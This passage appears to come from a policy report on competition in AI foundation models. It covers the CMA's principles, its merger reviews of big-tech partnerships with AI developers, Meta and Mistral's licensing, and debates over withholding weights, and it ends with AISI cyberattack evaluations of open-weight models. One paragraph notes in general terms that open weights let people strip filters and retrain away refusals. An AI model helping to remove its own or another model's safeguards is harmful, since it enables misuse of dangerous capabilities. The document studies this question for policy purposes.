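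| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for the parts of the supply chain they control | A more explicit link with transparency |

Under the access principle, the CMA would be concerned if a firm restricted key inputs to protect itself, or if a partnership made it harder for others to compete. Changes in the law could also make it harder to compete, without any misconduct. If courts or regulators limited the use of material from the public web, companies that have their own data or can afford to buy it would benefit. Early developers might also keep the advantage of having trained their models before the rules became clear.

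Open models help some firms get around a shortage of inputs, as the CMA had argued in 2023. Stakeholders added that university researchers benefit in the same way.

Diversity is still the principle most closely connected with open models. In its final wording, the CMA says that open models can help reduce barriers to entry and expansion. The CMA also calls for general and specialised models, so that customers can find one that suits the task. It would be concerned if the market stopped supporting this variety, for example because powerful firms steered it towards one kind of model or developers stopped releasing new weights. It noted that the supply of good open models might depend on a few large or well-funded firms.

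The principle of choice concerns what customers can do with that variety. Businesses should be able to develop a model themselves, work with a partner, use an API or add a ready-made plug-in, and take their data with them when they leave a provider. The CMA would be concerned if a powerful firm used its position in another market to distort these decisions. An open model gives customers another option, but a large supplier can still make it inconvenient to choose.

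### One business, from an API to its own model

The CMA reproduced a hypothetical example, from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, of a business that starts with an API and gradually does more of the work itself. An invented online furniture shop that wants an assistant to answer customers' questions shows how this might work. Its costs are also invented.

At first the shop uses an API, because it can try one quickly without buying or renting machines. It sends 10 million tokens a month at $6 per million and pays $60. Running its own copy of an open model would cost far more, about $8,000 a month, with roughly $3,000 for two rented chips and $5,000 for staff time.

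The assistant becomes popular, and the shop's use grows to 1 billion tokens a month. The API now costs $6,000 a month. The shop's own copy would still cost $8,000, assuming the two chips can handle the work, so the shop stays with its supplier. But if the supplier raised its price above $8 per million tokens, the shop's own copy would be cheaper. The open model therefore helps limit the closed model's price even though the shop isn't using the open model.

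Moving takes work, however. Suppose the shop would have to spend $24,000 once to fine-tune the open model, connect it to its website and test the answers. To recover that money within a year, it has to add $2,000 to the monthly cost of moving. The supplier can now charge up to $10 per million tokens before the shop has a financial reason to leave, a quarter more than if switching cost nothing.

The supplier then raises its price to $9. The shop now pays $9,000 a month, $1,000 more than running its own copy would cost, but it stays because recovering the $24,000 would take two years. Later the supplier announces that it will withdraw the model and offers a replacement at the same price. The shop would have to adapt and test its assistant again to use the replacement. If this would cost about as much as moving to the open model, the shop no longer has a reason to stay. It fine-tunes the open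 model and runs its own copy, perhaps keeping an API for the most difficult questions. Some stakeholders told the CMA that they already mixed models in this way.

The shop needed both diversity and choice to get this far. If nobody had released a suitable open model, it could only have moved from one company's API to another's. If its contract had tied it to the supplier for several years, or if it had been unable to extract the old conversations it needed for fine-tuning, the open model would have been little use to it. The CMA called the two principles "intrinsically linked" for this reason.

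### What can keep a customer from leaving

In 2023 some businesses told the CMA that switching models was relatively easy. When it asked more about this for the update, most stakeholders said they had never switched. The earlier answers are therefore weak evidence that customers could leave if a supplier raised its prices. One stakeholder compared the cost of switching with that of changing other software and thought it manageable. Others worried about exclusive contracts and technical obstacles. The CMA accepted that some cost was unavoidable but objected to unnecessary barriers.

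Legal protection can also favour established suppliers. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all promised to cover customers against certain copyright claims over their AI services. Stakeholders said that this influenced which model they chose, and that not every developer could afford to make such a promise. A business that downloads free weights may have no supplier to cover it if a copyright owner sues, which could make an open model less attractive than its price suggests.

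Some products are also hard to replace because they work closely with others. A company might prefer another firm's assistant but keep the one in its office software because that one can already read the company's calendars and documents. The CMA wanted services to work together, but several stakeholders doubted that the underlying models could do so without more technical standards. They did not want the largest firms to write those standards, because the standards could then exclude newer competitors. The CMA was also concerned about designs that push people towards a particular service, even when no contract or technical obstacle stops them from leaving.

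Model marketplaces, online services where a customer can choose among models from several developers, make switching easier for now. Amazon's Bedrock offered models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and others alongside Amazon's own Titan models, and Google's Vertex AI offered more than 130 models. The CMA thought these platforms currently supported diversity but might become "mechanisms of control" over distribution for the firms that ran them.

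The CMA did not explain in detail how that could happen. A cloud company might display its own model first, charge rival developers more or exclude competing models. Customers who had built their systems around the marketplace would then have to accept its selection or pay to move.

Open weights offer some protection against this, because several companies can host the same model. In 2024, Amazon, Google and IBM offered Llama 2 on their platforms, while Microsoft's was the only platform apart from OpenAI's own that offered OpenAI's models. A business using Llama 2 through Amazon was still renting it, as it would a closed model, but it could look for a better price elsewhere without changing models. It could also download the weights and run them itself, but if it did so on rented machines, it might well be paying one of the same cloud companies.

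### Meta's test of the principles

Open Loop, Meta's policy programme, worked with the consultancy Accenture to ask businesses for their views on the final principles. It published the findings in February 2025 as *Open Loop UK: Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles*. Meta had an interest in the result because it released the Llama models and was one of the six firms on the CMA's partnership map.

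Fourteen organisations based in the UK took part, including start-ups, public bodies and large companies. Most used or adapted models or built products on them. In September and October 2024 they completed a 20-question survey, and the researchers then interviewed their representatives for an hour each. The project also consulted outside experts and brought everyone together with officials from the CMA and other parts of government for a round table in London.

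Participants generally preferred open models, as these average scores out of five show.

| Subject | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of development | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Support for transparency and accountability | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Diversity of models available | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Security and data privacy | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Difficulty of staffing and integration (a higher score is worse) | 3.2 | 2.9 |

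There were only 14 respondents, so one or two people changing their answers by a single point could produce the gap on security and privacy. The difference on transparency is too large to explain that way, but it comes from a small group that Meta and Accenture assembled. Participants also said that fine-tuning an open model could require specialist skills that public bodies and charities struggled to afford, so even a free model might be out of reach for them.

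Only one organisation, 7% of respondents, reported any experience with "fully open" models. Others may have used open weights, because the survey had a separate category for downloadable models, where Llama would probably belong. Still, the figure suggests that some of the favourable scores reflected what respondents had heard about open models more than their own experience with them.

At the start, 36% of participants knew little or nothing about the CMA's principles. Accenture's foreword to the report refers to seven principles, although the CMA had cut them to six several months earlier. Participants found that the diversity and choice principles overlapped, and often used "choice" when talking about the variety of models on offer. Open Loop suggested renaming the choice principle to emphasise whether models can work together. It also recommended a glossary that explains the degrees of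 openness more fully.

Only two of the 14 respondents (14%) thought that a business could act on the access principle, and four (28%) thought so for fair dealing. Participants were unsure who should provide access and how much would be enough. These low scores partly reflect who took part. A recruitment company that uses an AI model has no scarce chips to share and no dominant operating system to bundle the model with, so it can do little about either principle. The firms with the most power to follow these principles were largely the cloud companies and chip makers, and their answers would have been a better test.

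Open Loop also recommended that the CMA encourage businesses to adopt open models. It argued that a firm running its own copy can keep sensitive information on systems it controls. This advantage is real, but the recommendation goes further than the CMA's principles, which call for both open and closed models without encouraging customers to favour either. It would also have helped Meta, whose strategy relied on other firms using the models it released.

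Participants wanted to know whether the CMA would use the principles when deciding to enforce the law. The CMA had promised another update for autumn 2024, but in September 2025 its page for the review still listed the April 2024 technical report as the latest publication.

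## Mistral and Meta: open models that depend on large firms

If the only good open models come from the large firms that open models are supposed to restrain, those firms can remove the restraint by keeping their next models closed. The CMA noted in April 2024 that good open models might depend on a few well-funded firms, and gave Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma and a small model from Mistral as examples. One person it consulted thought open development depended on large technology companies continuing to make open models available.

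Meta is itself a large firm, so the supply of Llama models depends on Meta's strategy. Mistral is not owned by a large firm, but it has relied on large firms for computers, cloud marketplaces and money.

### "Open first, closed later"

In June 2023, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described how a firm can build a strong position by starting open and closing later. The firm first gives its software away to attract business. As more people use it, the firm gains a steady stream of data and the advantages of scale. It then closes the system at a point when existing customers would find it hard to leave, and competitors can no longer build on it. The staff wrote that experience had shown this could undermine competition in the long run, but they gave no example.

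Open-weight models fit this account only partly. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own machines need not send the developer any data, so the developer gets less from the open phase than the owner of a free phone operating system would. It still gets a reputation, improvements made by outsiders, and engineers who know how to work with its models. Closing is also easier than it would be for a phone system, because the developer can keep its next set of weights private without withdrawing anything or breaking a promise.

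A developer can also partly close its models. In 2023 Stability AI, known for its image generators, introduced a membership scheme that still let customers run its models on their own computers. Personal use and research were free, but businesses had to pay. The cheaper commercial tier was for customers with less than $1 million in annual revenue, less than $1 million in institutional funding and fewer than 1 million monthly users. A start-up could still obtain the weights, but would have to pay more if it outgrew any of these limits.

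A company may release its first open models without planning to trap customers, then find that it can't pay for the next training run without selling something. The effect on customers is much the same as if it had planned this, but a regulator would have a harder time calling it misconduct.

### Mistral starts to charge

Mistral was founded in April 2023 and released its first models, including Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that allows commercial use. On 26 February 2024 it launched Mistral Large, its most advanced model at the time, without releasing the weights. Customers could use it only through Mistral's own platform or Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The CMA noted that Mistral's newest Large, Medium and Small models all came with paid commercial licences.

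On the same day, Microsoft announced a multi-year partnership that would give Mistral access to Azure's computers and help it find customers around the world. Mistral needed revenue, so it had its own obvious reason to charge for its best model. The public record contains no evidence that Microsoft asked it to keep the weights private, although the partnership made it easy to suspect that Microsoft had neutralised an open competitor.

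### The test of material influence

The CMA can review a deal under merger law only if the deal creates a "relevant merger situation" under the Enterprise Act 2002. This requires two businesses to have come under common ownership or control. In 2024, it also required either that the target had more than £70 million of UK turnover, or that the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal had increased that share. The CMA generally has four months to act on a completed deal, counted from completion or from when the important facts become public, whichever is later.

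Control has several levels, and the lowest is material influence. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) defines this as the ability to materially influence the target's policy on how it behaves in the market, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. An investor might have such influence if it can block important shareholder votes or has a seat on the board. A lender might have it if threatening to withdraw a loan would force the target to change course. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* points out that economic dependence can be enough, even if the influential company owns no shares.

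This makes the test potentially useful for AI partnerships, where a developer may depend on a cloud company that owns little or none of it. The CMA said a contract for computing power could confer material influence if it tied the developer to one supplier or restricted how the developer made money from its intellectual property. A clause that let a cloud company veto the release of a model's weights would seem to be such a restriction.

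### Why the CMA let the Mistral deal go

According to its case page, *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024), the CMA invited comments from 24 April to 9 May 2024, formally opened the inquiry on 16 May and closed it the next day. It decided that the partnership did not qualify for investigation.

Microsoft had put €15 million (about $16 million) into Mistral bonds that would convert into shares at a future funding round. Investors had recently valued Mistral at about $2 billion, so Microsoft's eventual stake would be around 0.8%. Microsoft had no board seat and no special veto. Other investors had bought most of the €120 million of bonds on offer, and Nvidia had bought more than Microsoft.

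The computing contract was potentially more important. The CMA found that it covered a "relatively modest proportion" of the computing power Mistral had under contract, and that Mistral would still get most of its supply elsewhere for nearly all of the contract's term. Mistral's agreement to offer its leading commercial models on Azure was not exclusive, and Amazon's marketplace and the data company Snowflake also offered its models. Neither agreement required Mistral to get Microsoft's consent for business decisions, and the plans for joint research were too limited to change the CMA's conclusion.

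On these facts the decision looks right, but outsiders can't check all of them because the CMA removed the size of the computing contract and the names of Mistral's main suppliers from the published version at the companies' request. The CMA established only that Mistral did not depend on Microsoft enough to give Microsoft influence. Mistral might still need large cloud companies. In the published decision, the CMA did not discuss whether the partnership had made Mistral less likely to release its weights.

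### Four more reviews

The CMA reviewed four other arrangements between large technology companies and AI developers.

| Arrangement | Decision | Did the merger rules apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes | Cleared, because Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No, the deal met neither size test | No further review |
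| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No, Google had not gained material influence | No further review |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No, Microsoft had not moved to a higher level of control | No further review |

The CMA applied its rules most broadly in the Inflection case. In March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired almost all of the start-up's team, and it also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats the team, its know-how and the licence as a business that Microsoft had acquired, because they allowed the same work to continue under a new owner. The law firm Weil called this a significant expansion of how the CMA applied its powers.

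To meet the 25% test, the CMA counted UK visits to chatbot websites and included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share, reasoning that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Inflection added between 0% and 5% to that share. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and competitors did not see it as much of a threat. The CMA showed that a company can't avoid merger control just by hiring another company's staff instead of buying the company, but it had chosen a case in which little competition was at stake.

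Amazon's deal was much larger. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a $4 billion investment, a right to be consulted on significant business issues and an agreement to use Amazon as Anthropic's primary cloud provider. The CMA never decided whether this amounted to material influence. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA did not find any product or service for which the two companies together supplied a quarter of the market. These size tests poorly suit a young developer, whose importance may lie in the models it will sell in a few years rather than last year's UK sales.

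Google also had consultation rights at Anthropic, and the two companies made competing models. But the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google lacked material influence. Google's shares carried no votes, it had no right to appoint a director, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. The earliest version of the letter that gave Google these rights dated from October 2022, but the CMA first learned of them in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's deal.

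The OpenAI case took longest. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* dates Microsoft's material influence from 2019. That was well outside the four-month limit, but a later move to a higher level of control would count as a new merger situation. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later. Because Microsoft might have helped to bring him back, the CMA investigated whether Microsoft now had de facto control, meaning that it could determine OpenAI's policy rather than only influence it.

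According to *Open and shut?* by the law firm Macfarlanes, the investigation lasted 15 months. During that time, in January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI loosened the arrangement that had made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power. OpenAI could now get much of its new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to match a rival's offer. The CMA relied particularly on this reduced dependence when it found that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not control. It added that this finding did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

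### How far merger control reaches

The CMA looked at five arrangements, including Mistral's, and blocked none. It found that the merger rules applied only to the Inflection case, so that was the only one in which it considered whether competition would suffer. The other four decisions therefore don't show that those deals were harmless.

Merger law tests whether one company has gained control or influence over another. Anthropic bought computing power from both Amazon and Google, took money from both and sold its models through both. The more evenly a developer divides its business among large firms, the weaker the case that any one of them influences it, even if it could not survive without them as a group. This result is partly justified, because a developer with several suppliers is harder for any one of them to pressure, and Mistral benefited from that. But the CMA's broader worry in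 2024 was that the same few firms appeared at every stage of supply, and a test that looks at one pair of companies at a time can't address that.

Merger control also can't keep a model open, because a developer can decide to sell its next model instead of publishing the weights without merging with anyone. Meta trains its models in-house, so there is no partnership to examine.

### Mistral's return to open weights

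Mistral partly reversed the shift from open to closed models that it made in February 2024, so it is not a clear example of "open first, closed later". In July 2024 it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research, while businesses that wanted to run the model themselves had to buy a licence. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, the same permissive licence as its earliest models.

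Mistral's funding announcement of September 2026, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, presents open weights as a selling point. Mistral offers them alongside computing capacity and finished products, and promises that customers will not be tied to one supplier's prices or plans. This is marketing, but it gives Mistral a commercial reason to keep releasing weights. Mistral is trying to win over banks and governments that want to control their own AI systems, and they would have less reason to choose it if it offered only an API.

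Mistral also has far more money than it did when the CMA looked at it. It raised €3 billion in the September round, 200 times what Microsoft invested in 2024. The round nearly doubled its valuation to more than €21 billion, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Samsung led the round, and the other investors included Nvidia, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, funds managed by BlackRock, and Luxembourg. Mistral did not name Microsoft among the investors. Mistral therefore depends less on any one backer, but its case supports the CMA's point that good open models come from well-funded firms.

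Mistral's relationship with Microsoft has also partly reversed. In 2024 Mistral was buying computing power from Microsoft. In July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that Microsoft would use part of the capacity Mistral was building in Europe and offer more of Mistral's models to its customers. The companies called the deal "multibillion dollar" but disclosed neither its exact value nor the amount of computing power, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, noted that Microsoft took no new shares but that the deal revived questions about European independence.

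If Mistral borrows or builds in expectation of Microsoft's payments, it may hesitate to do things Microsoft dislikes, just as it might with a big supplier. The CMA's guidance recognises customer relationships as a possible source of material influence, so Microsoft could have such influence even without new shares. Whether it does would depend on how much of Mistral's income comes from Microsoft and what the contract allows each side to do, neither of which is public.

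### The Llama licence

Meta has no such trouble with funding, because its advertising business pays for its models. Its Llama 2 licence allowed most commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed permission, which Meta could refuse. The user count covered the products of the company and its affiliates in the month before the model's release.

The licence counts users at the release date, so a start-up that later grew past 700 million users would keep its right to use Llama 2, though it might need permission for the next version. The limit therefore had little effect on newcomers. It mostly stopped Meta's largest competitors from using Meta's work for free, which does little harm to competition if the aim is to help smaller firms challenge them.

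Another clause, which mattered more to developers, barred licensees from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, apart from versions of Llama 2 itself. A company could build a shop assistant with Llama 2, but it could not use the model's answers to train an independent competitor. Meta relaxed this rule with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, allowing developers to use the model and its output to improve other models if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

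Meta can also change who gets the licence, and an open release can leave out a whole region. Its April 2025 terms for Llama 4 did not give companies based in the European Union the right to use the models, which handle both images and text. British companies were unaffected.

### Why Meta released its weights, and what it kept back

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why the company gave its models away in an open letter published with Llama 3.1. Meta did not earn its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost a company such as OpenAI. It also wanted to avoid having to build its services on a competitor's closed system, as it had with Apple's phones. Like the CMA, Zuckerberg thought a developer could benefit from outsiders' improvements. He also expected competition to be so close that giving away one model would not give others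 a large advantage.

These are good reasons for a company that is level with its competitors or a little behind. They are weaker for a company that thinks it is about to pull ahead, because the last reason no longer applies, and they also weaken if Meta starts to sell access to its models. The Llama licences do not oblige Meta to publish its next model.

Its later releases were mixed.

| Date | Model | What Meta did |
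|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, including a version with 405 billion parameters | Published the weights |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Published the weights |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model | Announced it while still training it, without publishing the weights |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Launched it in Meta's own products, without publishing the weights |

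In July 2025, between the last two launches, Zuckerberg wrote that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. He may well have been sincere, but a company that had decided to keep its best models closed for commercial reasons would say the same thing, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell which was the case. When Meta launched Muse Spark, it said it hoped to open later versions.

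For a competition regulator, Meta's motive matters less than how easily it changed its policy. Businesses had built on Llama for nearly three years, and Meta could launch its next major family of models on different terms without asking them.

### What a later closure takes away

A business that has downloaded Llama 3.1 can keep using it if it follows the licence, but its copy loses value with age. In the Inflection case, the CMA observed that technology in this field can quickly become obsolete without ongoing development, and FTC staff had made a similar point about models in 2023. An old model lacks information about recent events unless someone supplies it, and newer software may not support the model. Most importantly, the model stays the same while competitors' products improve.

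The invented furniture shop illustrates how this affects prices. Running its own copy of an open model cost $8,000 a month for 1 billion tokens, so it would pay at most $8 per million tokens for an equally good closed model. If a newer closed model answered more questions correctly and saved the shop $3,000 a month in staff time, the shop would pay up to $11,000 a month for it, or $11 per million tokens. If the model saved $10,000 a month, the limit would be $18 per million tokens.

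In general, the highest price the supplier can charge is

(monthly cost of running the open model + monthly value of the closed model's extra quality) ÷ millions of tokens used per month.

This leaves out the cost of switching, and cheaper chips would lower the first term over time. But if the value of the closed model's extra quality grows faster than the price of computing falls, the old open model puts less and less pressure on the closed one, even though it works as well as it did when the shop downloaded it.

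Fine-tuning can keep an old model useful for a narrow job, such as sorting customers' emails. But giving it abilities it lacks may take a great deal of further training, and the newcomer would then face the costs it had avoided by starting from an open model.

The loss from a withheld model is much smaller if another developer releases one as good. Mistral's return to permissive licences gave Llama's users one alternative, and Chinese developers had by then become a larger source of alternatives. Customers don't need Meta in particular to keep releasing open models, as long as some developer has enough money to train a good model and a reason to give it away each time the closed models improve.

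## The proposal to withhold the weights of the most capable models

Meta and Mistral kept some of their best models closed at least partly for commercial reasons. In November 2023, two months after the CMA's first report, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers would soon have a safety reason as well, because some models likely to appear in the near future would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

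They believed that open release had done more good than harm up to then, and they did not propose withholding the weights of any existing model. They worried about models that match or outdo people at a broad range of intellectual work and that might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They avoided the word "frontier" because a dangerous model stays dangerous after better ones overtake it. A criminal can keep using it until defences improve, long after its value to competition has faded.

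### What a developer gives up by publishing

Much of the argument comes from comparing a published model with one available only through an API. If an API provider discovers that people are using its model to write malicious software, it can change the model, block those customers or switch the service off. A developer that has published the weights can stop offering the download, but it can't recall existing copies or make anyone install a safer version.

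Safeguards are also weaker once the weights are public. Developers put filters around a model and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can remove the filters, and further training can undo the refusals or add dangerous abilities. A safety test of the original model is therefore a poor guide to the versions other people make from it.

An API provider can also see what customers ask for and inspect the data they use for fine-tuning, whereas nobody monitors a copy of the model on a private computer.

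Seger and colleagues concluded that openness favours attackers more in AI than in ordinary software, but only tentatively, because the balance varies from one model and use to another. They drew the comparison from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe. Programmers might argue that publishing software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because more people look for flaws. Attackers will often find a software flaw anyway, and programmers who know about it can usually fix it completely and send out the repair automatically. But a flaw in a model may have no identifiable cause, and fixes are often only partial. Some users also won't want the fix, because safety updates often remove something the model could do.

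Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents for a 750-word prompt. The CMA valued open models because they spare start-ups the cost of training, but they also spare criminal gangs that cost. Some misuse might need only a few answers from the model, so the running cost would hardly matter.

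### What the alternatives would leave for rivals

Seger and colleagues thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways. The benefits they had in mind were outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI, of which competition was one part. The CMA cared more about whether a rival could build on a model without depending on its developer, and most of the alternatives offer little by that standard.

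| Alternative | What it offers | Does it give rivals an independent base? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Time to watch how people use a model before publishing it | Only if the developer eventually publishes the weights |
| Research API | Deeper access for approved researchers | No, the developer still runs the model |
| Gated download | A copy of the weights for vetted recipients | Yes, for those the developer accepts |
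| Audits, expert testing and rewards for reporting flaws | Independent evidence about risks | No |
| Plug-ins | New uses built by outsiders | No, they stop working without the developer's model |
| Shared governance | A public say in the developer's decisions | No, although it could lead to fairer access |

In a staged release, the developer offers increasingly powerful versions through an API and studies the effects of each before releasing the next. If nothing goes wrong, the developer can then publish the weights, and rivals get everything an immediate release would have given them, but later. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that competitors could take customers from a developer that waited, unless regulation made the whole industry wait. Waiting would most hurt developers trying to challenge the closed leaders with open models, since the leaders don't publish their weights anyway.

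A gated download gives recipients a copy of the weights, but the developer chooses the recipients. Seger and colleagues expected developers to favour collaborators who served their market interests, and suggested that an independent body decide which researchers get access. The same body could in principle give commercial rivals access, which would come closest to replacing an open release. But every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leak would make the weights public without anyone having decided to release them openly, as happened with the first LLaMA.

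Under the proposal, the model's developer or an outside auditor would review each plug-in before publication. That may be sensible for safety, but a developer with its own shopping assistant should not have the power to reject a rival's.

Shared governance covers citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards and a "golden share" that can outvote all other shares. Arrangements like these could be used to tell a company to treat competing businesses fairly. But those businesses would still be its customers, and would lose access to the model if the company failed or withdrew the service.

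Seger and colleagues thought open release did less for competition than its supporters hoped, partly because the most capable models are costly to work on and partly because the firm that releases a model can profit from outsiders' improvements. But they thought it helped most with fitting existing models into new products, the kind of entry the CMA wanted to protect. They also accepted that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors.

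### The test of marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agreed that developers cannot recall published weights and can do little to monitor their use. They disputed how much anyone could conclude from this. (Their co-authors included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open release, as well as many academics.) They wanted researchers to estimate marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Their test has six steps:

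1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The risk from an open model depends partly on what happens between its output and any harm. For example, a model may write a very convincing fraudulent email, but email filters can catch it whether a person or a machine wrote it. The extra risk is then smaller than the model's writing ability would suggest.

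Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger, though this did not make them wrong. In two assessments of their own, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier to produce and the harm was already happening.

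The two groups disagreed more sharply about biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to dangerous information compared with the internet. Seger and colleagues had cited a warning from Anthropic that the effect was probably small in 2023 but could become serious within two or three years. They could both be right, because Kapoor's group was assessing the evidence on existing models, while Seger's was considering what developers should do before there was evidence on the next ones.

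The disagreement is over who should have to prove their case. If critics of a release must first show actual harm, the proof may come from a model whose weights are already public and cannot be withdrawn. But if a forecast of harm is enough, developers may withhold models for years over a danger that never materialises, and the largest firms will face less competition in the meantime.

The result also depends on what the analyst compares the new model with. Closed models are not perfectly safe, so Kapoor and colleagues wanted analysts to examine how well API safeguards work rather than assume that they do. If analysts compare each open model with the one before it, every release may pass because it adds only a little risk, even if the tenth model is far more dangerous than the first.

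Kapoor and colleagues did not present their test as a complete rule for release decisions. It offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. It also does not cover dangers that nobody has yet thought of, which were a large part of Seger and colleagues' concern.

### Why the best models favour a few firms

Anton Korinek, an economist and one of Seger's co-authors, had already studied how foundation models affect competition. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several could, as with a town's water pipes.

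The reason is that a developer pays for computing power, data and staff before it sells anything, and then pays relatively little for each answer. Its average cost per million tokens is

(training cost ÷ millions of tokens sold) + running cost per million tokens.

Suppose training costs $100 million, roughly the estimate that Vipra and Korinek reported for GPT-4, and running the model costs $1 per million tokens. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has an average cost of $2 per million. A rival with the same training and running costs that sells only 1 trillion tokens has an average cost of $101 per million. If the rival can start from equally good free weights and spends $1 million on fine-tuning, its average cost falls to $2, the same as the leader's.

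This example makes open models look better than they are, because the free weights are usually not as good as the leader's. Vipra and Korinek noted that models trained to imitate a stronger model's answers did not close the gap, since they copied its performance on ordinary questions but not its full range of abilities. The example also assumes that running a model is cheap. The CMA put more emphasis on running costs, and higher running costs reduce the leader's percentage advantage.

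The leader also gains an advantage because one model can serve many industries and because the inputs that had worried the CMA are scarce. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, which can be built with older chips and less specialised engineers. They therefore saw less need for competition policy for those models, although even they might need some regulation.

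They thought open models reduced the danger of concentration but increased the danger of misuse. They did not conclude that concentration was safer, because although fewer developers are easier to monitor and may feel less pressure to rush, firms with monopoly profits can also afford to build more powerful models sooner and to lobby more against safety rules. Withholding weights could therefore reduce the risk of misuse while increasing the risks from concentration.

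Vipra and Korinek argued that competition authorities should keep the market open to new entrants by examining exclusive computing contracts, acquisitions, below-cost pricing and early access for favoured customers. Authorities could also stop cloud companies from investing in model developers, or break up firms as a last resort. Regulators should also treat the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety and reliability, independent audits and perhaps licences. Vipra and Korinek wanted equal access too, so that a developer could not favour its own products or charge similar customers different prices.

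Equal access would matter much more if developers kept their weights private, because businesses that compete with their supplier would have fewer alternatives to it. Equal access would protect a writing-assistant start-up from a supplier that also sells a writing assistant, but the start-up would still depend on that supplier's model. Price caps would be harder to set correctly, because costs change quickly and the regulator may not know them. Safety rules can favour large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. Vipra and Korinek left it to competition authorities to compensate for that advantage.

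### How far open models trail in cyberattacks

Much of the recent British evidence concerns cyberattacks. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) contains AISI's first public estimate of the gap between the best open and closed models.

AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a technical person without security training, and the hardest need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also gave the models a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly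 seven months before it.

AISI used these results to estimate a gap of four to seven months for the best open model, compared with six to ten months for models it had tested through most of 2025. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been a leading model even when it was new.

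The tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show how often an attack would succeed against a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and may therefore have slightly underestimated them.

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open models lag behind closed ones by less than a year. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a cycle in early 2025 in which closed models moved ahead and an open model soon nearly caught up.

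AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, on 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws.

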